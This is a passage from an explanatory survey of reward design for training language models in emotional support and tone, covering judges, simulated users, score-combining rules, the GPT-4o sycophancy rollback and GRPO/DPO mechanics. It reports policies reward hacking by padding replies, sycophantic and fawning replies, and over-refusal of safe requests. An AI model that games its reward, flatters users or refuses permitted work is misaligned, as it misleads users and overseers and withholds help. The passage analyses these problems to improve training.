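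**Rewarding the reasoning.** The judge itself needed training, with its verdicts checked against the labelled pairs. The team multiplied two terms:

judge's reward = reasoning quality × correct verdict

The score is reasoning quality multiplied by verdict correctness. Reasoning quality runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many key steps the analysis contains and whether it follows the required format. Correctness is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict with reasoning worth 0.6 therefore scores 0.6, and a wrong verdict scores 0 whatever its reasoning. If the terms were added instead, a wrong verdict with the same reasoning would score 0.6. The paper reuses the same symbol in the policy's reward, so it is unclear whether the multiplier applies there too.

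The team also trained a variant of the judge that rewarded only the verdict. Its reward soon levelled off near the top, and then its accuracy on held-out examples fell because it was overfitting to the training pairs. With the full reward, accuracy kept improving. Manual inspection suggested that the variant relied on stylistic features and reasoned poorly.

The final judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, was 93.30% accurate on test pairs from the annotators who had supplied its training data. Its accuracy fell to 69.00% on out-of-distribution pairs, whose replies came from a different model, Kimi-K2. The judge had to choose the right reply in both orders of presentation to be counted correct, so random guessing would score about 25%. The same model without this training scored 56.57% on the Kimi-K2 pairs, so what the judge learned generalised to some extent. A policy in training also drifts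 away from the replies its judge has seen, so 69.00% is the better guide to the judge's accuracy during policy training.

The same comparison weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that general models are unreliable judges of empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.83% on the first set and 91.97% on the second, well ahead of the company's judge on unfamiliar replies. It needed a very long prompt, written with psychologists, and performed far worse when the team shortened the prompt. The strongest argument for the trained judge was therefore that thousands of Gemini calls with the full prompt would have been too slow and expensive for training.

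### Accuracy against behaviour in training

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained a scalar model, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, on the same preference pairs. It beat their generative judge on both test sets, scoring 98.00% and 78.29%. They then used each model as the reward for a policy.

With WorldPM, replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few training steps, regardless of content. The golden replies were typically longer than the rejected ones, and the team concluded that WorldPM had learned to judge replies mainly by length. A model that does this would also score well on a test set built the same way, which may explain part of the 98%. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and the team saw no such jump in length.

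This contrast does not isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the generative judge also compared each reply with a reference and returned only win or lose. When the team gave WorldPM a reference, reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Replacing its continuous score with a win-or-lose result also delayed reward hacking. Some of the generative judge's robustness therefore came from how the team used its output, and both measures can also be applied to a scalar model. The generative run also included the human-likeness judge, which may have discouraged rambling.

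The finished assistant completed 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the model it started from completed none. Its score on a test of memory, consistency and common sense fell from 45.5% to 34.6%, mostly because of the fine-tuning that preceded the reward training. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the support conversations and also wrote the golden replies and the references, so it was likely to favour an assistant trained to resemble them.

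### The mood of a simulated user

Echo-N1's judges score a single reply to a prewritten conversation, without seeing how the user would respond. A simulated user supplies that response. It is a language model that plays a person with a problem, talks to the policy over several turns, and updates a numerical rating of how the person feels. That rating is used as the reward.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent built a system that scores replies using simulated users. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator writes the user's private thoughts, adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The conversation lasts at most ten turns. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100, so a score of 80 gives a reward of 0.8.

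Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because each change in the score follows from reasoning that a developer can inspect. This use of "verifiable" is looser than in mathematics, since nothing outside the simulator confirms that a person would have felt better.

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of such conversations, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the gain reflects both better support and a better fit to how DeepSeek-V3 simulates a comforted person. The gain was smaller on everyday chats outside the training topics, from 37.8 to 62.1, but these used the same kind of simulator.

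The policy came to use praise and deeper expressions of empathy much more often, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy, but the same change would be expected if the simulated users liked praise. The users' hidden intentions offer some protection, because flattery that misses what a user came for should not satisfy them. However, scoring ends with the conversation. A simulated student may leave in a better mood after reply A than after reply B, and there is no later turn in which they could regret it.

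Policies scored lower when Wang and colleagues trained them with a user that was harder to please. This user accepted 33.1% of the policy's attempts at support, compared with 52.4% for the original user, and revealed less about its feelings. The policy trained with it scored 66.4, compared with 79.2 for the policy trained with the original user, and also did worse when the stricter user administered the test (44.7 against 59.6). For a version that did not reason before replying, the score fell from 61.7 to 19.8, probably because a weak policy almost never pleases a very reserved user and so gets too little reward to learn what works.

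### A newer simulator and a human check

The simulator in *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks negative emotion and the user's relationship with the assistant separately. Each scenario has its own starting point, realistic target and point of failure on each scale. If negative emotion starts at 75 with a target of 30 and ends at 48, it has fallen 27 of the 45 points needed, for a score of 0.6. If the relationship starts at 15 with a target of 50 and ends at 29, it has risen 14 of the 35 points needed, for a score of 0.4. The reward is the average of the two scores, 0.5. Movement towards the point of failure gives a negative score.

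Besides scenarios about comforting people, there is a group in which the user pressures the assistant, which must hold a boundary without becoming cold. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the user worse off in this group, although nearly all did well at comforting. Refusing to endorse the student's decision calls for a similar skill. The targets allow for this, since success means a less frustrated user, not a satisfied one. But the formula does not check whether the assistant held the boundary, so the score reflects this only if the simulated user reacts as instructed.

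Simulators also ranked their own underlying models higher. When Qwen3-Max played the user, it ranked third of the 15 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked tenth. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user, it ranked second and Qwen3-Max ranked eleventh. Human annotators, who talked to the models themselves in more than 4,000 comparisons, ranked the two eighth and ninth. Excluding the self-scored models, the human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. That is good enough for choosing between models, but the disagreements were systematic. People liked replies that put the assistant on the user's side, with phrases about working things out together, more than either simulator did.

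Zhu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-Max as the user, rewarding individual turns as well as the outcome. Its score rose from −22.4 to +22.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, it rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so about nine-tenths of the gain remained. The gain shrank most in comforting users and building rapport, where success depends most on a judgement of warmth. The published human ranking covers only the 15 existing models, so it can't show whether people would notice the improvement.

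The choice of simulator affects absolute scores even without training. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), one method of guiding the assistant scored 67.9 when DeepSeek-V3 played the user and 54.4 when Claude Opus 4.6 did. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out a related weakness, which is that a simulator that both plays the user and scores the replies can settle into giving high scores easily. Having a separate model do the scoring may help. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* uses one in its simulation to score each reply before the simulated user answers it.

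### Cost, transparency and resistance to reward hacking

The table compares the designs by what each needs to score eight attempts by the policy, what a developer can inspect, and what problems appeared in the experiments above.

| Design | Work for eight attempts | What a developer can inspect | Trouble in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | Eight numbers | The numbers | Replies grew to the maximum length |
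| Similarity model | Eight comparisons of two texts | The numbers and the comparison text | Rewarding plain resemblance made replies worse |
| Generative reward model | Eight written analyses | The reasons given for each verdict | Some judges rewarded strange or incoherent replies |
| Simulated user | Eight conversations, with up to 80 user turns in RLVER | The user's thoughts and mood after each turn | Scores depended on which model played the user |

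The size of a scoring model can affect how much compute it needs as much as its design does. WorldPM has 72 billion parameters, so producing its single score may take more compute than a short analysis by a small judge. PrefBERT needs far less than either, provided that reference answers already exist. Simulated users usually need the most, but they require no preference labels and are the only design here that credits a reply for what happens several turns later.

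Written reasons make errors easier to find. A developer who read the empathy judge's analysis of reply A could see that it left out the downsides of quitting, while a scalar model would output only a high score. But the reasons are also generated text and can mislead. Gemini's defence of the rambling passage would have reassured a hurried reader. The reasons are most useful when someone regularly checks a sample of them against the replies.

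Only NatureSelect directly compares designs on reward hacking, and its results favour the generative judge over the scalar model. The format alone does not explain this, because the prompted judge and the judge without context also wrote out their reasoning, and policies exploited both. Showing the judge the conversation, comparing each reply with a reference and returning only win or lose all made exploitation harder. Wang and colleagues argue that their simulated users were also hard to exploit, since replies did not simply grow longer as scores rose. That rules out padding but not praise, which a simulated user may rate more highly than a real one would. Testing for this would require people to talk to the trained assistant.

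## Combining tone, style and safety in one reward

Developers who care about tone, style and safety often score each one separately. The training algorithm needs a single number to determine whether to make each reply more or less likely, and by how much. If one reply is warmer and another is safer, the separate scores don't determine which to reinforce. The developers have to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that rule determines how much loss of safety extra warmth can offset.

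### How the rule changes the ranking

Suppose three scorers grade replies to the student who wants to quit, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Reply A, which endorses quitting, gets 0.9 for tone, 0.9 for style and 0.3 for safety. Reply B, which suggests waiting, gets 0.7 on each, perhaps because the scorers mark it down for contradicting the student. Another reply, D, gets 1.0 for tone, 1.0 for style and 0.5 for safety. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining the scores.

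| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Average, with a gate at 0.5 for safety | 0 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In an average, a higher score on one measure offsets a lower score on any other at a fixed rate. A leads B by 0.2 in tone and 0.2 in style but trails by 0.4 in safety, so they tie. Counting safety twice would put B ahead of A, 0.70 to 0.60, but D would still win with 0.75. A larger weight on safety penalises unsafe replies more heavily but does not rule them out.

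The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. For A this is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3), or 0.54. A low score has a large reciprocal, so it pulls the result down sharply. At A's scores, a small improvement in safety raises the result nine times as much as an equal improvement in tone. Perfect tone and style would lift A only to 0.56. But D beats B, because the penalty is much milder when no score is very low.

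A gate sets a reply's reward to 0 if its safety score falls below a threshold, however well it scores on tone and style. Above the threshold, high scores can offset low ones as usual. Reply D is exactly at the threshold and keeps its reward of 0.83, but a safety score 0.01 lower would reduce that reward to 0. The gate therefore needs a scorer that is accurate near the threshold. It also gives slightly unsafe and severely unsafe replies the same reward, so if every sampled reply fails, the policy can't learn which was least unsafe.

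Of these rules, only taking the lowest score ranks B above D. But under that rule, improving any quality of a reply except its weakest does not raise the reward.

No rule can correct a flaw that the scorers don't detect. If the safety scorer detected only dangerous instructions, it might score A at 0.9, and A would then win under every rule in the table.

### Adding the scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, combined four scores using the simplest rule, a sum with equal weights, and used the result as the reward for GRPO. The scores came from a small language model trained by multi-label regression to predict human ratings of politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from a prompt and reply. The policy generated four replies to each of about 6,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the researchers kept another 1,000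 prompts for testing.

The 7-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 0.655 to 0.756. Safety improved most, from 0.62 to 0.82, followed by politeness, from 0.61 to 0.71. Meaningfulness rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. A 14-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 0.705 to 0.787.

Each baseline was the same model before this training, and the reward model used in training also graded the test. These figures therefore show mainly that GRPO raised the score it was optimising. A small human check gives some independent support. On 100 prompts, three annotators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's replies from before and after training. They preferred the new reply in 72% of cases and the old one in 10%. The paper's abstract mentions a comparison with PPO and DPO, but Li and colleagues ran neither.

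The experiment also did little to test how the sum handles conflicting goals. A courteous refusal to provide a bomb recipe scores well on both politeness and safety, and all four scores rose in all three sizes of model. In the student's message, tone and safety conflict, which is where a sum is weakest. Li and colleagues call their equal weights somewhat arbitrary and acknowledge that the method does not support a hard minimum for safety. If the trained model had failed their final check on sensitive prompts, they would have raised the safety weight and continued training.

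Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so a score that barely varies among them has little effect on their relative rewards. If four replies range from 0.5 to 0.9 for tone but only from 0.68 to 0.72 for safety, tone will largely determine which ones the algorithm reinforces.

Li and colleagues argue that predicting the four scores separately helps keep them in balance. When they trained their smallest policy with a model that predicted only the combined score, safety reached 0.72 instead of 0.70, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the policy refused somewhat too often. Both reward models estimate the same total, so two perfect ones would have given identical rewards. The difference must come from prediction errors or from chance, and one comparison on a small model isn't enough to show which. A more certain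 benefit of separate scores is that developers can see which quality is getting worse.

### PERM's harmonic mean

A harmonic mean suits qualities that are all necessary. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score empathy, which the paper treats as a process that fails if any part fails. The policy writes an analysis of the user's state before replying. GPT-4o-mini then rates, on a five-point scale, how well the analysis grasps the user's feelings and their causes, how well the reply expresses that understanding, and how the user would probably receive the reply. The system converts these ratings to a range from 0 to 1.

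Suppose the expression and reception scores are both 0.9, but the analysis of the user is inaccurate and scores 0.3. The harmonic mean of the three scores is 0.54, as it was for reply A, so warm phrasing does little to compensate for the inaccurate analysis.

Another judge, called the bystander, rates the reply from 0 to 1 for clarity, accuracy, concision and freedom from flattery. The system subtracts half the difference between this rating and 1 from the reward. A length penalty subtracts another 0.001 for every token (a word or piece of a word) beyond 768. These penalties are applied outside the harmonic mean, so the policy can still accept a larger penalty in exchange for a higher score elsewhere. If flattery raised the empathy score by 0.2, it would offset a fall of up to 0.4 in the bystander's rating.

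Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 3,000 prompts. Its score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence judged by a language model, rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. In the abstract, they claim a gain of over 10% on state-of-the-art baselines, but the 10.8% in the results is measured against the model before training. The best competing method, which trained the same model with a general-purpose reward model, reached 62.3, so PERM's lead was 4.3 points, or about 7%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was already strong gained less, rising from 83.1 to 85.7.

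In a study with 68 participants, PERM's empathy was preferred to that of the general-purpose reward model 66.7% of the time on EQ-Bench3 scenarios, but participants split evenly on simpler everyday dialogues. The advantage may therefore be limited to harder social situations, although the margins of error were about ten percentage points.

The researchers also removed one judgement at a time. Without the judgement of the analysis, the score fell to 62.3, the largest drop. Without the bystander, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but the overall score fell to 64.9. Wang and colleagues report that the policy produced fawning replies when the bystander's influence was weak or absent, which is good evidence that a reward for empathy needs a counterbalance. They also cite work that found that training models to be warm made them less reliable.

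None of these tests replaced the harmonic mean with an average, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the harmonic mean. PERM also has no safety judge, and reply A could score well on all three empathy judgements. The bystander judge might mark reply A down for flattery, but its rubric covers the quality of the conversation, not the consequences of the advice.

### MOCC-R1's gate and bounded discount

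*MOCC-R1* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward in which a safety failure overrides the other components. Its policy reads the transcript and video frames of a counselling session, describes the client's state, sets out a plan, and then writes the counsellor's next reply.

A language model first classifies the conversation as needing no special action, a safety assessment or immediate support. It then checks whether the reply provides what is needed without adding anything harmful. The safety score is 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails. The total reward is this score times a weighted sum of the scores for the other qualities, so an unsafe reply gets no reward. Echo-N1's reward for its empathy judge similarly gives no credit for reasoning if the verdict is wrong.

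The sum behind the gate gives 70% of its weight to similarity with the real counsellor's reply, 15% to matching the counsellor's level of empathy, 10% to varied wording and 5% to the required format. A good reply that takes a different approach from the counsellor's can therefore lose much of its reward.

The other new element is a check on whether the reply follows from the plan. A judge grades how well the plan fits the conversation and how well the reply carries it out, with 1, 0.6, 0.3 or 0 for each. The system takes the lower grade as the consistency score and calculates

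final reward = outcome reward × (0.5 + 0.5 × consistency)

Suppose the outcome reward (the weighted sum after the safety gate) is 0.60. If the plan scores 1 but the reply scores only 0.3 for following it, the multiplier is 0.65 and the final reward is 0.39. Since the multiplier can't fall below 0.5, a good reply with a poor plan keeps at least half its reward. Zheng and colleagues chose multiplication because adding a bonus for consistency could over-reward a bad reply that faithfully followed its plan.

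MOCC-R1's consistency factor reduced the share of inconsistent outputs to 11.82%, from 43.28% for a baseline trained the same way without it. GPT-5.5 judged the outputs, while a different model had supplied the rewards. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students in clinical psychology also compared the two systems on 300 examples. They found MOCC-R1 more helpful in 67.2% of comparisons and less helpful in 10.3%.

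Adding the factor made the policy's tone less like a human counsellor's. The gap between their emotional reactions widened from 9.90 to 13.16, but the measure does not show whether the replies had become too emotional or too cold.

The results provide little evidence of whether the gate improves safety. MOCC-R1 passed the safety test 99.76% of the time, while a version trained only to imitate counsellors' replies, with no gate, passed 99.87% of the time. Every other system tested also passed more than 99% of the time, so there were very few unsafe replies for a gate to prevent. The argument for the gate is theoretical, and it assumes that the judge recognises danger.

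### From adding to multiplying at OpenAI

OpenAI has used both a sum and a product to combine safety with helpfulness. It developed rule-based rewards because annotators' labels did not always match its policies. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new labels, whereas a developer can edit a written rule.

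The method works as follows:

1. Researchers write propositions, which are statements about a reply that are either true or false. Examples are that it contains a short apology, or that it is "judgmental towards the user".
2. They write rules that say which combinations of propositions make a reply ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a brief refusal without moralising. A request for methods of self-harm calls for a refusal that acknowledges the user's emotional state.
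3. A language model grades each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
4. A fitting procedure gives each number a weight, chosen so that better replies outrank worse ones in a set of synthetic examples.
5. During training, the system adds the weighted numbers to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only about helpfulness.

Fitting the weights removes some of the guesswork in choosing them. Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a preachy refusal at 2.0 and a plain one at 1.5, and the grader gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being judgemental. The fitting procedure is designed to put the better reply ahead by at least 1 point. If this were the only proposition, its weight would have to be about −1.9, giving totals of roughly 0.3 and 1.3. The weight depends on how strongly the ordinary score favours the worse reply,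 which a developer choosing weights by hand might not know. But the total is still a sum, so a high enough ordinary score could outweigh the penalty.

Mu and colleagues compared three policies on 353 prompts. Members of the team labelled the replies without knowing which policy had written them.

| Training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
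| Helpfulness data and human feedback on safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so the winner again depends on the rule for combining scores. Rule-based rewards gave the best balance. The policy trained on human feedback was safer but refused about 15% of safe requests. A crisis service might still prefer it. It was also safer on 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, avoiding disallowed content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based policy.

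The human-feedback baseline was also harder to build. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation because the labels contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The imbalance had this effect even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team corrected the data before the comparison.

Rules can cover tone as well as content, as with the proposition about judgemental language. Getting the tone right was harder for self-harm prompts than for plain refusals. With the default settings, the policy's style on self-harm prompts was poor, and the team improved it by including more of these prompts in training. Mu and colleagues warn that the method may be harder to apply to subjective tasks. For the student, a developer could write a proposition such as "endorses a major decision without discussing alternatives". Chi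 and colleagues found that language model judges agreed moderately well with trained annotators on endorsement, so a grader could probably apply this proposition, with some errors.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it introduced safe-completion training. Earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead reward the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy:

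reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety earns 0.18. A refusal with an explanation and useful alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.60. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.10. Like a gate, multiplication removes the reward for severe violations, but it still distinguishes minor violations from serious ones. The helpfulness score also gives credit for supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, so a reply that disappoints the user for good reason can still score well.

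Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. They report that the safe-completion model was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. They also report that its remaining failures were less severe and that it was more helpful overall. A comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3 showed a similar pattern, but those two models differ in many other ways.

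The test prompts covered wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, so the results don't show how well the method handles emotional support. Reply A breaks none of the policies on those topics. Unless the safety policy also covered harmful encouragement, A would score 1 for safety, and the product of its safety and helpfulness scores would depend only on how helpful it seemed.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method is meant to make the reply more constructive without changing the model's decision to refuse.

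### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before GPT-5, OpenAI changed the mix of reward signals used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and had to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A student who said they planned to quit might well have received something like reply A.

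OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the models use memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback likely amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Outsiders can't check this explanation because OpenAI has not published the weights or an experiment that removes one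 change at a time.

A small calculation shows that the explanation is plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores reply B at 0.8 and reply A at 0.6, while a new signal that rewards agreement scores B at 0.5 and A at 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the weight, B still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If developers then add a second signal with the same scores and another 20% of the weight, A scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Each addition would pass a test on its own, but with both in place, training would reinforce A even though the primary signal still scores B higher.

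Before launch, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. The agreeableness that the new signal encouraged would therefore tend to improve the A/B results.

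Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and users who liked the model, and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

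*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to give users more ways to adjust the assistant's personality.

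The fuller account of 2 May added changes to the launch process:

- OpenAI would treat problems with behaviour, including personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add evaluations for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

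The launch commitment works like a gate, since good ratings can no longer outweigh a serious fault in behaviour. But it applies to the decision to release a model, not to the reward that trains it. The promise to favour long-term satisfaction does apply to the reward, but keeping it requires delayed ratings, which are much harder to collect than a thumbs-up.

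## What GRPO and DPO do with the score

The training algorithm uses the reward to update the policy. This can magnify small differences between replies, including ones that have nothing to do with quality.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each reply with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. One step works as follows:

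1. The policy writes a group of replies to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. The reward model scores each reply.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. This gives the reply's advantage: A = (score − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes every token in a reply more likely if the reply's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
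5. It also penalises drift from the reference model.

The last two steps maximise the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each reply and then over the replies:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the reply. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how far one step can move the policy.

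D estimates the drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D = q − ln q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. When the two models give the token the same probability, D is 0. When the policy gives it a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gives it 0.25, D is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, so the penalty for that token would be about 0.008.

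Subtracting the mean removes any error that affects all the replies equally. If the reward model scores every reply to the student 0.2 too high, the advantages stay the same. An error matters when it favours some replies in the group over others.

### Why nearly equal replies get full-sized updates

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the student who wants to quit. The table shows two sets of scores they might receive.

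| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.141 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

With the widely spread scores, the best reply might suggest waiting while the worst tells the student to quit. With the close scores, all four replies might give the same advice equally warmly, and the top one might differ only by starting with "Okay". GRPO reinforces the top reply equally strongly in both cases.

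This problem affects tone more than mathematics. If a verifier marks four solutions correct, their scores tie and the policy does not change. A reward model with continuous scores rarely produces a tie, so training nearly always reinforces some reply.

Random scoring errors do limited harm because they favour different habits on different prompts and partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for "Okay" pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

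Combined rewards have a related weakness. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every response in a group gets the same main score, a side reward such as length alone determines the advantages. A tiny bonus for brevity then has as much influence as a real difference in quality would. For this reason, *EFRame* uses simple right-or-wrong rewards where possible, but tone can rarely be scored that way.

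### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed leaving out the division by the standard deviation, so that the advantage is just the score minus the mean. In the example, the top reply's advantage becomes 0.01 with the close scores and 0.20 with the spread ones.

Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, also stops dividing each reply's update by its length. That division penalises each token of a bad 400-token reply a quarter as much as each token of an equally bad 100-token reply, so the policy can learn to make its bad replies longer. In tests on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO. But those tests used right-or-wrong rewards, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform with a noisy score for tone.

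Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence more relevant to tone in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They treat each score as true quality plus noise. When replies are almost equally good, most of the spread in scores is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chat prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing, although the margins of error for creative writing overlap slightly. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the chat and writing tests.

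*RAGEN-2* (2026) supports the explanation with a proof that the division puts a lower bound on the error in each prompt's update, and that this bound rises as the variance of the scores falls. In the example, the close scores have 1/400 the variance of the spread scores, so with equal noise the bound would be 400 times higher.

The division can also distort what an assistant tells users about uncertain outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division pushed models towards overconfident predictions, and that models trained without it stayed well calibrated. A support assistant trained with the division might therefore sound too sure that a student's resit will go well.

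But removing the division does not always help much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested this on opinion survey questions and found no clear difference with groups of two replies, and only slightly better results without the division with groups of four.

Removal also has a drawback, because prompts with widely spread reward scores then dominate training. If scores spread widely for dramatic messages but not for everyday ones, the policy learns little about tone in everyday conversation, even where the small score differences reflect real differences in tone.

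Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO still weights prompts by difficulty, as *DisCO* (2025) shows for right-or-wrong rewards. If a share *p* of replies pass, the prompt's weight is p(1 − p). Suppose a safety check is the only reward. A prompt on which one reply in ten fails then has a weight of 0.09, which is 36% of the 0.25 for a prompt on which half fail. With the division, it would be 60%. Removing the division therefore slows learning from rare safety failures.

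### Other repairs

Developers can instead skip prompts whose scores barely differ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends this, along with reward models that distinguish better between outputs. In the example, a standard deviation cut-off of 0.05 would drop the close scores and keep the spread ones. However, the policy never learns from the skipped prompts, some of which may involve small but real differences in tone.

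Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, replace the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of outputs in a group, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They call the inflated difference between nearly tied scores an "illusory advantage" and blame it for image generators that drifted towards dark or oversaturated pictures while their scores rose. Using win rates reduced reward hacking in their image tests, but the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size.

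Win rates don't make the update smaller when replies are nearly equal. Four almost identical replies ranked in a strict order still get win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages run from 1.34 to −1.34. The method relies on comparisons being more accurate than separate scores. If the comparing model always prefers "Okay", that reply gets a win rate of 1.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases a correction on how much the reward model's weights would have to change to switch a reply's advantage from positive to negative. An advantage based on a score difference of 0.01 is likely to be fragile by this measure. The calculation is simple unless the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, in which case the method needs an approximation that takes more compute.

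### DPO's implicit reward

DPO has no separate score to magnify, but a reward is still present in its mathematics. In RLHF, the policy that best balances reward against drift has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward that a policy implies:

implicit reward = β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

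The full expression has another term, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(implicit reward of chosen reply − implicit reward of rejected reply)

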